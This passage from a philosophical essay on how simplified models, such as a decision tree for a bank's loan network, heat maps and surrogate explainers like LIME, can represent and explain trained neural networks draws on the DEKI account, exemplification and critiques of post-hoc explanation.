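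The analyst must also decide which behaviour the tree is meant to model. Scores of 58 and 5 both lead to a refusal, so a tree that models the verdicts well is a very coarse model of the scores. If the tree is meant to model the network's steps, it is wrong at line 4.

One sentence can settle all this, such as "These lines stand for the verdicts of the January version on applications from adults." Sartori notes that people can establish denotation simply by deciding on it, and that it can remain implicit, just as people use proper names without thinking about how names work. Callender and Cohen were right on this point. Colleagues have to go along with the decision, but if they do, denotation requires nothing more. Nguyen and Frigg mention the similar case of Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty, who cannot make "glory" mean "a nice knockdown argument" on his own.

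Because denotation is so easy to establish, it is not evidence of anything. A researcher who writes "home-ownership check" beside one unit in a diagram of the network gives readers a handy name for the unit, but no reason yet to think that it checks home ownership.

### Wrong models

The stunt planner's formula was still a model of the jump even when the angle was wrong. Nguyen and Frigg say the same of an empty barrel that a shipbuilder who lacks plans and measurements uses as a model of an ocean liner. Sartori (2026), in *Representation and Artefactualism*, gives the example of a poor treasure map, which is still about the place it shows even though someone who reads it correctly and digs at the cross finds nothing.

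If errors stopped the tree from being about the network, we could not criticize it for the seven applications in every 100 on which the two disagree, because a model can be wrong only about something it represents. This is the main reason to reject any definition that requires a model to resemble its target in order to represent it.

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord set a different boundary between poor models and things that aren't representations. On their account, a poor model yields few true conclusions that matter to the inquiry, while something that justifies no relevant conclusion doesn't represent the target. They admit that the boundary is blurred. One of their cases is a pair of equations for predator and prey numbers, which ecologists applied to Canadian records of lynx and rabbit pelts. Some of the rabbit data fitted the predator equation better than the prey equation.

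Sartori's counterexample is the steady-state model in cosmology, published in 1948 to explain the expansion of the universe without a Big Bang. Physicists developed it for almost twenty years without knowing whether its predictions would hold, and in 1964 astronomers detected a background radiation that was incompatible with it. Nobody concluded that it had never been a model of the universe. Its supporters may have had good grounds for some of their inferences, so the case does not quite refute the five conditions, but it fits Sartori's view better. Researchers often propose an account of how a network works before testing it, and if the account fails every test, it is natural to say that they had a wrong model of the network.

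Deciding whether something is a model of N is therefore easy, but P learns very little from a yes. It is harder to say what P may conclude from the model, and the five conditions are a good checklist for this, whatever their merits as a definition. In one respect they are easier to meet for a network than for most targets. Sartori observes that scientists usually cannot check a target directly and have to rely on established theories and other models. With a network, the analyst can put any application through both the tree and the network and compare the results. Claims about the network's inner steps are harder to check, because someone first has to work out where in the network to look.

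### Tools before representations

All these accounts assume that the analyst made the tree to represent something. *Artefactualists*, among them Knuuttila, Currie and Sanches de Oliveira, think that philosophers have overemphasised representation. They argue that a model is first of all a tool that people build and manipulate for some purpose, and that many useful models represent nothing.

The loan tree could have several such uses. The bank could scrap the network and adopt the tree's five lines as its lending policy. It could also treat them as a specification for its next network, as an architect's model guides the construction of a building that does not exist yet. Or the analyst could fit trees to a small practice network to perfect the technique before trying it on the real one. Biologists similarly develop a method on one organism and then use it on another.

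Knuuttila gives a subtler example from economics. Milton Friedman's models linked cycles in monetary policy and inflation to a particular causal story. In 1970 James Tobin built a model on very different, Keynesian assumptions that produced the same cycles. Knuuttila finds it hard to name a real economy that Tobin's model was about. But the model showed that the cycles could not establish Friedman's causes, because other causes would produce them too.

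A colleague of the analyst could do the same with a second tree that has a question about postcodes in line 4 and agrees with the network just as often. Even if the colleague doesn't claim that the network uses postcodes, the second tree shows that 93 per cent agreement is no evidence that the network uses home ownership in particular.

Sartori tries to combine the two views. He defines a model as an object that people have interpreted and use to display some of its properties, which philosophers call exemplification. A model doesn't need a target. People can also use it to represent something, and they begin to do so when they let the model denote a target and attribute properties to that target. Sartori adds that we can learn about real economies even from Tobin's model if we read it as a claim about what could happen in them. The second tree would then be a claim about how the network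 could be reaching its verdicts, given what the bank knows.

The combination seems right, and it removes most of the conflict, because artefactualists are explaining what makes something a model, while denotation bears on what makes it a model *of N*. But artefactualists have another good objection, which is Knuuttila's complaint that philosophers who focus on the relation between model and target neglect the actual means scientists use to represent, such as diagrams or physical machines.

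The analyst could replace the five lines with a table that has a row for every combination of answers. With income in 200 steps of $1,000, debts as a whole percentage from 0 to 100, and a yes or no for missed payments and for home ownership, the table would have 80,800 rows. It could denote the same version of the same network, give the same verdicts and support the same inferences about them, so on almost every account above it would represent the network as well as the tree does. But a reader can see at once from the five lines that income comes first and that a missed payment outweighs low debts. To learn this from the table, they would have to search through it, as with the table of 1,024 pieces.

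## What must a model show, beyond standing for the network?

The loan tree and the table of 80,800 rows denote the same network and give the same loan decisions, but only the tree makes it obvious that income comes first. The concept of exemplification, from Nelson Goodman, the critic of similarity, helps to explain the difference. An object *exemplifies* a property if it has the property and also refers to it. The usual example is a royal blue chip on a paint manufacturer's card, which refers to its own colour, so a customer can use it to choose a paint. The words "royal blue" refer to the colour without having it, so they don't exemplify it. The chip is also rectangular, but it doesn't exemplify that shape, because in a paint shop it doesn't refer to it.

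Which properties an object exemplifies depends on the setting. Nguyen and Frigg point out that the same chip could exemplify rectangularity in a geometry class, or acid-free paper for a paper merchant. The setting must also give people access to the property. Catherine Elgin, the philosopher who extended Goodman's theory to science, calls an exemplar a "telling instance". A chip too small to see can still be blue, but it is useless in a paint shop. The shipbuilder's small ship exemplifies its resistance in the towing tank but not in a travel agent's window, where nobody can measure it. Denotation does not provide this access, so the analyst's coffee mug could denote the network without teaching anyone about it.

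Goodman and Elgin's ideas about art and science in general also fit the models of the bank's network. Both the tree and the table have the property that an income below $30,000 always leads to refusal. In the table, that property is hard to see, like the colour of the tiny chip. Someone who used a program to sort and summarise the rows might see it, and the table would then begin to exemplify it for that person.

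The same reasoning applies to the network N itself. It has every property of its own procedure, but it exemplifies hardly any of them to a person reading the file, so an exact duplicate of N would not help P, the person who wants to understand it. A useful model has to make accessible to P some property that is relevant to how N works.

### Churchill as a bulldog

When a cartoonist draws Churchill as a bulldog, the drawing denotes Churchill and is also a bulldog-picture. Goodman distinguished denoting a subject from being a picture of a certain kind, because either can occur without the other. A painting of a unicorn is a unicorn-picture but denotes nothing, because there are no unicorns. A lightning bolt can denote the fastest greyhound at the races without being a dog-picture. Science has similar cases. Nguyen and Frigg mention that police in Chicago have used a model of epidemics to represent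 crime.

Goodman and Elgin call the combination *representation-as*. In Nguyen and Frigg's version, X represents Y as Z if X denotes Y, X is a Z-representation that exemplifies certain properties, and X imputes those properties, "or related properties", to Y. By this definition, the loan tree represents the network as a clerk working through a list of questions. A colleague could represent the same network as a points system that adds points for income and subtracts them for debt.

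The words "or related properties" are a problem because nobody knows in advance which properties of a clerk apply to several million weights. People who see the cartoon of Churchill as a bulldog conclude that he was tenacious, not that he had a tail, because they already know which of a bulldog's properties apply to a politician.

### From water to money

Nguyen and Frigg fill this gap with their *DEKI account*, named for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. One of their examples is a machine that the economists Phillips and Newlyn built from tanks, pipes, valves and pumps to model an economy.

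The machine becomes a model only when people *interpret* it by pairing some of its features one-to-one with features of an economy. The flow of water stands for the flow of money, the setting of a valve for the tax rate, and the level in one tank for a bank's reserves. People also set a scale, such as one litre for a million units of the model's currency. If two litres then flow into the treasury's tank, the model's treasury has received two million. The tank holds water, not money, but Nguyen and Frigg say that the machine has the economic property *under the interpretation*, and that this is enough for it to exemplify the property.

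A model M is therefore a pair (X, I), an object X with an interpretation I. It needs no target, so a model of a bridge that nobody ever builds is still a model. M represents a target T if and only if four conditions hold:

1. M denotes T, and in some cases parts of M denote parts of T.
2. M exemplifies properties Z₁, …, Zₘ.
3. M comes with a key K that associates these with properties Y₁, …, Yₗ, which may be the same or different.
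4. M imputes at least one of the properties Y₁, …, Yₗ to T.

The fourth condition is shorthand, since it is the user who claims that T has the property.

Suppose a finance minister uses the machine to think about Britain. The minister turns the tax valve, and the flow that stands for consumer spending drops by 10 per cent. The machine now exemplifies a fall in spending of that size. Claiming exactly that figure for Britain would be rash, so the minister's key might convert it to "between 5 and 15 per cent", or just to "spending would fall". The minister then makes that claim about Britain, and the claim may be false.

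The interpretation, which treats water as model money, is easily confused with the key, which turns facts about model money into claims about Britain. Someone could know what every pipe means and still not know how far to trust the machine's numbers.

The shipbuilder's problem shows how much a key can contain. At a scale of 1:100, one might expect to multiply the small ship's resistance by 100. In the nineteenth century the engineer William Froude found that this is wrong. Part of the resistance is friction, which Froude calculated separately, with a formula derived from towing planks through a tank. The rest comes from making waves, and for that part the two ships are comparable only at speeds that produce the same wave pattern:

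V_model / V_ship = √(L_model / L_ship)

where V is speed and L is length. At those speeds, the wave-making resistance R grows in proportion to the displacement Δ, the amount of water that each ship pushes aside when afloat:

R_ship = (Δ_ship / Δ_model) × R_model

The shipbuilder therefore tows the small ship at 1 metre per second to learn about a liner travelling at 10 metres per second. The liner is 100 times as long, wide and deep, so it displaces a million times as much water, and its wave-making resistance is a million times as great. If the small ship's resistance is 0.4 newtons, the liner's is 400,000 newtons. Multiplying by the ratio of their lengths, 100, would have given only 40 newtons.

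Other keys are much simpler. On the London Underground map, red stands for the Central line by convention, and the key for litmus paper translates colours into degrees of acidity, which they do not resemble. A key can also weaken a claim. In the predator and prey equations, anything that kills both species always raises the prey's share of the total. Sartori follows Nguyen in reading this, for real fish, as a claim about susceptibility, meaning that fishing makes the prey's share more liable to rise. Nguyen and Frigg give no general recipe for keys, so scientists have to specify one for each model.

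### A key for the loan tree

Nguyen and Frigg use ships, bridges and economies as their examples. This section extends their account to models of trained networks.

The object X is five lines of text, the interpretation I links "income" to yearly income and so on, and the target is the January version of the bank's network. The analyst has not supplied a key, and at least two are possible.

| What the tree displays | With a key for verdicts | With a key for steps |
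|---|---|---|
| Line 1 refuses incomes below $30,000 | The network refuses nearly everyone below about $30,000 | The network compares income with a threshold |
| Line 4 approves homeowners | The network approves most homeowners who reach this line | The network checks home ownership |
| Line 1 comes before line 4 | Nothing | The network deals with income first |

Line 4 is true under the first key, because homeowners are common in the postcodes that score well, but false under the second. Two people could disagree about whether line 4 is correct and both be right, because they are using different keys.

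So anyone who offers a model of a network should state its key, including which displayed properties carry nothing over to the network. Under the first key, the order of the lines is one such property, although readers notice it first. They should also state how precise the key's claims are, as "nearly everyone" and "about $30,000" do here. A critic can then test those claims. To test the one about steps, for example, a critic can change the home-ownership input, keep the postcode fixed, and see whether the score changes. Without a stated key, the analyst can answer any awkward result by saying that the tree was never meant that way.

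The DEKI conditions do not limit the size of the key, but P must, because a model is only as transparent as its key. Without a limit, anyone could produce a one-line model, "approve good applicants", with a key that translates "good" into several million weights. The model and key together would be perfectly accurate, but P would understand the network no better than before.

Some simplifications need what Nguyen and Frigg call a *limit key*. The stunt planner's model sphere meets no air resistance, but the car meets a little. If the sphere's path approaches its path without air resistance as the resistance shrinks to zero, the limit is *regular*, and the planner may infer that the car will fly nearly as the model does, at least as far as air resistance goes. If the path at exactly zero resistance differs from the one approached as resistance shrinks, the limit is *singular* and the inference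 fails.

Researchers who simplify a network by setting a small weight w to zero could reason in the same way. In a network built from the on-off units described earlier, an applicant's score approaches the simplified score as w shrinks, so the limit is regular for scores, but it may not be for verdicts. Suppose the simplified network gives an applicant exactly 60, the lowest score that earns a loan, and any positive w pulls the score slightly below 60. The verdict is then "refuse" for every positive w, however small, and "approve" at zero. A key that is sound for scores can therefore be unsound for verdicts near the cut-off. Even for scores, w may have to be very small for the simplification to be accurate, since some networks react as strongly to slight changes as the ten-fold one does.

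### Robins, heat maps and watermarks

Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, uses Elgin's theory of exemplification to assess the pictures that researchers in explainable AI (XAI) produce to explain image classifiers. Mann finds that philosophers have largely overlooked this use of the theory. The analysis concerns one kind of understanding, knowing why a classifier puts certain images in a class such as "robin". According to Mann, a person who understands this can also judge whether the classifier would put a new image in that class.

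A viewer has to work out which of an example's many properties it exemplifies, and whether those properties are typical of all the images that the classifier calls robins or only of a few. Mann compares a snapshot of a bird with a drawing in a field guide. The snapshot may show an odd specimen among several other birds, whereas the drawing leaves out the clutter and may have small arrows that point to the red breast. Mann calls examples like the snapshot *samples* and examples like the drawing *exemplars*, and argues that most current methods produce samples.

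Some methods explain a class by showing several real images from it, such as images typical of clusters in the data. These are meant to exemplify the features that the classifier typically relies on. The viewer knows that the images stand roughly for typical members of the class, but has to guess which features matter. Most people shown a dozen robins will settle on the red breast, but the classifier may be responding to the background or to a photographer's watermark that nobody noticed. If it is responding to the watermark, they will wrongly expect it to recognize a robin in a photo without one.

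A heat map colours the areas of one image that most influenced its classification. The colours work like the arrows in the field guide, helping to exemplify the location of the influential features in that image. This narrows down what those features might be, but Mann notes that a heat map picks out regions, not features. If a bird's breast is highlighted, its colour, texture or outline could have influenced the classification. A heat map also can't display a property of the whole image, such as brightness. And because it explains a single classification, it gives little guidance about other images. Mann adds that in several experiments some of these methods proved insufficiently sensitive to what the classifier was doing. Heat maps from such methods are meant to exemplify features that matter to the classifier, but fail to do so.

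Example images show the viewer which class of images is at issue but not which feature, while heat maps give a better idea of the feature but not of how far it applies. A method called Anchors is meant to show both the feature and its range by finding patches of an image that, when present, almost guarantee the classification. But viewers often can't tell how closely a new image must match the patch.

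Mann thinks *feature visualisation* works best for this purpose. A program generates an artificial image that makes the classifier respond as strongly as possible, for example with the highest probability of "robin". Such an image has fewer irrelevant features than a photograph. But if the program has few constraints, the images are surreal and show several distorted, partial robins at once. Strong constraints make the images look natural but bring back irrelevant features that usually accompany robins.

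Mann's account of the loan tree suggests how a missing key can spoil a heat map, though Mann does not use the word "key". One program might use red for pixels that raised the score for "robin", while another uses it for pixels that changed the score in either direction. A red patch of sky would mean in the first case that the classifier treated the sky as evidence of a robin, but in the second it could mean that the sky counted against one. A viewer who does not know which program made the picture cannot tell whether the sky raised or lowered the score. Leaving out the range of application is just as bad. Mann mentions skin-cancer classifiers trained mostly on images of light-skinned people. An example image of a melanoma from such a classifier may show little about how it treats darker skin, and users need to be told so.

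One objection to Mann's proposal is that making a good exemplar requires the understanding it is supposed to give. The field-guide artist, for example, already knows that the breast matters. Mann replies that this is true of teaching but not of research. In one project, researchers generated pictures to find out what each of about 10,000 units in an image network responded to most. The reply is fair as long as the method for generating the pictures is reliable, which researchers have to check separately.

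Another objection is that classifiers may rely on features too foreign for people to recognise. Changes too small for people to see sometimes make a classifier give an absurd label. Mann answers that some units do match familiar concepts such as snow or houses, and that in one study people could predict a classifier's odd labels when choosing from a short list. He adds that if the features did turn out to be unintelligible, probably no other explanation would work either. That doesn't seem to follow, because a feature that no picture can convey might still have a short mathematical description, as the folds do.

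Even a perfect exemplar would answer only part of P's question. P would learn which images the classifier calls robins and what they have in common, but not the steps the classifier takes from pixels to the label. Pictures of single units go further because they concern parts of the network, but 10,000 such pictures do not show how the parts work together.

### Can a key be wrong?

In a chapter on the misuse of maps, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord object that the DEKI account cannot "distinguish justified surrogative inferences from unjustified ones". They hold that an analysis of representation must block unjustified inferences, and that DEKI therefore fails Frigg and Nguyen's own requirement that an account explain how people use a model to reason about a target. Frigg and Nguyen (2022) quote this charge in *DEKI and the Mislocation of Justification* and defend the account against it.

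The loan tree gives a reason to take the charge seriously. An analyst who reads line 4 with the key for steps satisfies all four conditions. The tree denotes the network, it displays a check on home ownership, the key carries that check over unchanged, and the analyst imputes it to the network. Under the account, this reading counts as representation just as the sensible reading about verdicts does, and the account gives the analyst no reason to avoid it. The same risk arises in an economic example that Khalifa, Millson and Risjord use to illustrate how a conclusion can differ from a model's content. In the model, a higher money supply correlates with inflation, and the user concludes that increasing the money supply will raise inflation. One could treat the step from correlation to cause as part of a key, but it would still need support.

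The defence, as Sartori reports it, relies on a distinction between two kinds of correctness. An inference is *derivationally correct* if, like the inferences Contessa calls valid, it follows from a proper reading of the model, which here includes the key. It is *factually correct* if the target has the property inferred. The model alone can establish only derivational correctness. Establishing factual correctness requires examining the target itself or other evidence and theories. Sartori adds that models often supply hypotheses for testing, so scientists hope to gain justification by the end of an inquiry and do not need it before a model can represent.

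A conclusion can be factually correct without being derivationally correct, and vice versa. Suppose a reader misreads line 2 as covering missed payments at any time, and so predicts a refusal for someone who missed one three years ago. The network does refuse, but because of the postcode. The prediction is factually correct by luck, but derivationally mistaken. The analyst who follows the key for steps reads correctly but reaches a false conclusion about the network.

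DEKI seems to survive as a definition of representation, though Millson and Risjord maintain that the distinction does not rescue it. If DEKI ruled out every unjustified inference, it would have the same trouble with untested models as the five conditions had with the steady-state model. But the distinction can be applied only after someone has written down the model's key, a limitation that matters for networks. Whether a user has read a model properly depends on its key. Where nobody has stated one, as with the loan tree at first, there may be no fact about whether a user who takes line 4 as a step is misreading the tree or reading it correctly and getting a false answer.

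The critics are also right that P needs more than representation. A key can be explicit and short but still unjustified. Shipbuilders can justify theirs because Froude worked it out from observations and it applies to one hull after another. The analyst has no comparable grounds. The tree's 93 per cent agreement with the network supports the key for verdicts but, as the colleague's second tree showed, not the key for steps. To justify the key for steps, the analyst would have to look inside the network and find a part that does what line 4 describes.

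## Does a network itself represent the world, and does that help people read it?

Suppose the analyst looks inside the bank's network, finds a hidden unit that is active for almost every homeowner and hardly anyone else, and labels it "home ownership". The label records a fact about the network only if the unit really represents home ownership. Otherwise, the label is the analyst's invention and could easily mislead, since the unit may be responding to postcodes instead.

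Research on networks relies heavily on such labels. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher, describes researchers who ask whether an image network detects fur, and whether it detects fur in an earlier layer than limbs. They hope the answers will explain how the network does its task and why it sometimes fails. P would also find a model of the network much easier to follow if its parts were named after things in the world. But philosophers disagree about whether any parts of a network deserve such names, and some doubt that even a whole network represents anything.

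### Weights without meanings

In some models, every part stands for something. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call these models *elementwise representational*. Their example is a researcher, Laura, who studies the grades of students in Portugal, where marks run from 0 to 20. Laura first fits a straight line:

maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

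A student with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55, has a predicted maths grade of 10.46. The prediction rises by 0.77 for each extra point in Portuguese, so it is about 12.3 for a student with 15.

Laura then trains a three-layer network on all the variables in the data, including the students' ages and their parents' education. The average squared error on new students falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but no number in the network has the kind of meaning that 0.77 has. Suppose a large positive weight connects the Portuguese grade to a hidden unit. A better grade may raise or lower the prediction through this unit, depending on the weights in later layers, and it has no effect through the unit while the unit is off.

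The philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2022 that networks are mere instruments. People give each symbol in an ordinary equation a meaning, so the same equation can describe a mass on a spring or the size of an animal population. With a network, they give meanings only to the inputs and outputs. Training sets the weights, and engineers pick the number of layers because it works well. Since the network predicts just as well without any further meanings, Boge concludes that its inner parts have no content, and that scientists can't use them, as they stand, to understand the mechanisms behind the data. Boge knows that researchers have matched some units in image networks with edges or colours, but he thinks a model is a device that conscious agents use, so talk of a model inside the network is only a metaphor.

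The argument works for representation that depends on users. Denotation requires somebody to decide what a thing stands for, and nobody has decided that for the weights. But an internal representation depends on what later layers do with a pattern of activity, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that networks that process language have parts with content. One place to look for this content is in the directions of the *embedding space*, where such a network places each word as a point. Many theories tie this sort of content to a function that the pattern has acquired through natural selection or learning, and it is unclear whether training is similar enough to either to provide one.

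The evidence on single units is mixed. Freiesleben and colleagues show that pictures of a cat's head, a car and a bee each activate the same unit of an image network. They also cite experiments in which changing a unit did not affect the output in the way its label suggested. They call the analysis of single units hopeless, which goes too far, because their examples show that a label can be wrong or incomplete but not how often this happens. They themselves mention image-generating networks in which changing a unit did change the matching thing in the picture.

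### What a whole network can represent

Laura can learn from the network without labelling a single weight. Training pushes it to make its squared errors small, and the best possible predictor by that measure gives, for each kind of student, the average maths grade of all such students. To find out how maths grades go with Portuguese grades, Laura can therefore average the predictions for students who have the same Portuguese grade:

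E[Y | Xₚ] = E[m(X) | Xₚ]

Here Y is the maths grade, Xₚ the Portuguese grade, X everything known about a student, and m the best predictor. E[… | Xₚ] means the average among students with a given Portuguese grade. If three students had 14 in Portuguese and predicted maths grades of 10, 12 and 14, the average for that Portuguese grade would be 12.

The trained network only approximates the best predictor, so the answer is approximate too. In Laura's data, maths grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17. Outside that range the true averages may be far from the estimates, and very few students scored below 8. Freiesleben and colleagues say that such a network represents only as a whole, or *holistically*. They add that without further assumptions the method reveals only associations, so the curve gives Laura no reason to think that better Portuguese lessons would improve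 anyone's maths.

Duede, who compared networks to highly idealised models in 2023, also thinks that they represent as wholes. He changed the emphasis in a 2025 revision, which describes their capacity to represent as "largely global" and finds no good reason to believe that it divides into stable local parts with meanings of their own. This is more cautious than Boge's position because it leaves open the possibility that such a reason will be found.

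Emily Sullivan developed the comparison with idealised models in 2023, using *toy models*, which are extremely simple and unrealistic. In Thomas Schelling's toy model of segregation, counters of two colours move around a checkerboard when too few of their neighbours match them. Even a mild preference for matching neighbours produces a sharply divided board. No city works like this, but people can translate the result into the weaker claim that such preferences make a city prone to segregation.

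Sullivan argues that networks distort their targets too and that we can deal with the distortions in the same way. For example, a network that classifies skin lesions receives pictures shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. It can still represent the lesions, just as a colour negative can be a picture of a particular person, provided somebody knows how to translate it. Not every part inside the network has to represent something, as long as people can turn facts about the whole network, such as which features most influenced a classification, into claims about skin.

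### Does anyone have to interpret the parts?

Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that comparing networks to toy models overlooks how differently people use the two. On Schelling's board, squares stand for homes and counters for households, and people learn about segregation by watching where the counters go. People who use a network for prediction instead put in data and accept the answer it computes as a claim about the target.

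Kieval first considers *substantive* accounts, which explain representation by a relation between model and target, such as similarity or denotation. He counts DEKI among them. On his reading, all these accounts require users to divide the model into parts and match those parts with features of the target. Scientists have no agreed way to do this with a generic network, one designed without much regard for their subject. So on these accounts, the network does not represent the target.

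*Deflationary* accounts explain representation only in terms of the practice of drawing justified inferences. Kieval applies two of them to a generic network and is unhappy with both results. He finds that the network can meet several of Khalifa, Millson and Risjord's five conditions but fails the characterisation condition, because nobody has interpreted its inner structure. Suárez's looser account might count the network as a representation, but then any practice of inferring something about one thing from another would count as surrogative reasoning, which Kieval fears would make the concept trivial.

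The argument depends on the claim that users must interpret a model's inner parts, which seems wrong even on the accounts Kieval discusses. The shipbuilder interprets the small ship's speed and resistance, but not the grain of its wood. Laura's network can likewise meet the four DEKI conditions without anyone interpreting its hidden units. Laura has decided that the network is about students in Portugal. The inputs and the output have meanings, and under those meanings the averaged curve displays a rise in maths grades. Laura's key turns the rise into a claim about averages, with a margin of error, and Laura makes that claim about the students. Characterisation requires an interpretation that suits the inquiry, and an inquiry into how two grades are related needs only an interpretation of the inputs and the output.

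Kieval could reply that most users never draw such a curve and only read off predictions, which may not count as reasoning about a model. But this reply concerns how those users use the network, and the same network becomes a model as soon as someone uses it as Laura does.

So a whole network can represent the world even when nobody has interpreted its parts. This doesn't help P much, because Laura's curve would look the same whatever steps the network took to reach its predictions.

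### Meaning from the architecture

Kieval's own proposal is about networks whose designers use knowledge of the subject to choose the architecture. He calls this *indirect characterisation*, because it connects the network's structure with the target without anyone interpreting individual weights. His example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers based some of its layers on the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is never greater than the length of a detour through a third. If amino acids A and B are 4 units apart, and B and C are 5 apart, then A and C can be at most 9 apart. A generic network might predict 12, which is impossible.

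According to Kieval, a good fit between architecture and theory gives scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe that the network has learned real structure. He also says that networks represent only when designers build theory into them. His argument doesn't justify such a sharp distinction, because he writes that a generic architecture gives weaker support for that belief, so the difference is one of degree. A model can also represent its target before anyone has much reason to trust it, as the steady-state model of the universe did.

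Built-in theory can make a network somewhat easier to read. In an *equivariant* network, turning the input turns the output in the same way. If someone rotates a molecule by 90 degrees, the forces that the network predicts on its atoms also rotate by 90 degrees. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that such networks acquire internal representations consistent with physical geometry. If the designers have made three numbers in a hidden layer turn with the molecule, P knows before training that these numbers will behave like an arrow in space. But P does not know what the arrow represents, which might be a force, the direction to a neighbouring atom, or something that has no name yet. Scientists still have to work this out by analysing the network after training.

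### From the network to the world

Laura's curve was about averages. Scientists often want more than that. They train an accurate network, use an explanation method to find out what it relies on, and take the result as a discovery about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine this reasoning, which has two premises and a conclusion:

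1. The network is reliable, so its predictions match what happens.
2. The explanation is faithful, so the network does rely on feature X, as the explanation claims.
3. Therefore X is part of how the phenomenon works.

An explanation can be right about a network even when the features it identifies have nothing to do with what the network is meant to detect. In a study that Oh and Jin discuss, DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect a viral infection in chest X-rays. Heat maps suggested that the networks relied partly on the small markers that show which side of the image is left. A further test confirmed this: swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers have nothing to do with the disease, but the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers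 helped to identify an image's source. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

Testing at new hospitals exposed that mistake, but it won't always expose mistakes of this kind. Suppose that sick patients lie differently from healthy ones on the X-ray table at every hospital tested. A network that detects posture would then make the same predictions for all these patients as one that detects disease, and testing more such patients couldn't distinguish the two networks. Researchers would need an image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture, which they could produce by altering an X-ray, or a ward where everyone lies the same way. Either way, they would need to know something about the disease or the posture that they can't get from the network or its explanation.

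Oh and Jin argue that even a network that is right about every possible input can mislead scientists about the system it predicts. Suppose a machine folds and stretches a strip of dough ten times, and two networks predict exactly where a raisin in the dough will end up. One network has ten folding layers, and the other adds up the outputs of a single hidden layer of 1,023 units. A faithful explanation of the second network would describe a long sum, and a scientist who took this for an account of the machine would be wrong. A scientist with the first network would be right, but only by luck, because the evidence that the network was reliable and the explanation faithful would have been just as good for the second.

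The inference fails because neither premise is about how the phenomenon works. We check reliability by comparing predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the network, so checking either more carefully will not help. The missing premise is that the network and the phenomenon share the relevant steps, and it needs support from elsewhere, such as established theory or experiments on the phenomenon itself. Without that support, Oh and Jin would treat the explanation as a possible source of hypotheses at best, and they think that even a hypothesis needs some connection to other knowledge, or a way of testing it, before it deserves attention.

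Kieval's proposal might suggest that the architecture could supply the missing premise. Oh and Jin accept that it can, but argue that the knowledge then comes from the designers. Someone who examines AlphaFold2 and finds that its distances tend to obey the triangle inequality has learned nothing new about proteins. The architecture also leaves open how the network carries out each step, so the same problem returns at a finer level of detail.

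Oh and Jin's conclusion may be slightly too broad. They argue that the two premises can't support claims about structure, and they include claims about what would happen under different conditions. But if a network agreed with the dough machine on every input, including inputs that experimenters had set themselves, it would correctly predict where the raisin would have ended up from any other starting point. Their argument seems right about mechanism, because this agreement still wouldn't show whether the machine folds the dough.

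### Reading the network

None of this undermines P's inquiry. P wants to know how N works, and a faithful explanation is about N, so P can stop at the second premise. The discovery about the X-ray markers disappointed anyone who hoped to learn about the infection from the networks, but it is what P would want to find out. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly separate *auditing* a network from learning about the world through it. An auditor may study single units, or the network's response to unrealistic combinations of inputs, even though these correspond to nothing in the world.

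P doesn't require N to represent anything, either. The folding network has no subject matter unless somebody gives it one, yet anyone can understand it from the words "fold ten times". Laura's network represents something, but Laura doesn't know what steps it takes. So a network can be readable or represent the world without doing both. Where parts of a network correspond to familiar things, using their names helps P by making the model shorter and easier to remember.

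So the analyst can set aside whether the unit that is active for homeowners represents real homes, and test what it does in the network. One test is to change only the home-ownership input, as with line 4 of the loan tree, and see whether the unit responds. The next is to change the unit's activation directly and see whether the score moves as expected for a unit labelled "home ownership". If the unit follows the postcode instead, the label is wrong, even if the unit picks out homeowners accurately in the bank's records. If it follows a combination of inputs that has no name, the analyst can write that combination as a formula and use it in the model.

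## Can a simplified and partly false model give understanding of a network?

Any formula short enough for the bank's analyst to use will probably leave out something the network does, and so be false of some applicants. Many tools for explaining networks are designed to tolerate such errors. They fit a simple surrogate model to the network and present how the surrogate works as an explanation of the network's decisions. Some critics think these explanations are made up.

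### The rationalisation objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong", because if a surrogate agreed with the original model everywhere, people could use the surrogate instead. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

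Rudin would object to a surrogate model even if it agreed almost perfectly with the original. US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race to its scores, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this may well be a mistake. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can come close to the scores of a program that doesn't use it. The loan tree has the same fault when it uses home ownership and the network uses the postcode. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions", and would rather replace the original with a model people can read. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. Replacing the program is sensible advice for a court, but it doesn't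 help P, who wants to understand a network that already exists.

The philosopher Will Fleisher calls this the *rationalisation objection*. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, quotes a version by Babic and colleagues, who say that surrogates give only "ersatz understanding", and restates it as an argument:

1. The surrogate works differently from the network.
2. The surrogate does not always give the same output as the network.
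3. A surrogate with both of these faults probably gives no significant understanding of the network.
4. So such surrogates give no significant understanding.

The second premise has exceptions. "Fold ten times" is exactly true of the folding network, and Schlüter's trees always give the same outputs as the networks they came from. Rudin allows for such cases by saying that the original model was already interpretable. But nobody has an exact short description of most large networks, so the argument depends on the third premise.

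### How LIME explains one decision

Fleisher tests that premise on LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME doesn't try to describe the whole network. It fits a linear formula to the network's behaviour around a single input, in five steps:

1. Take the input whose output needs explaining.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of it.
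3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Find the linear formula that best matches the network's outputs, counting errors on heavily weighted copies the most.

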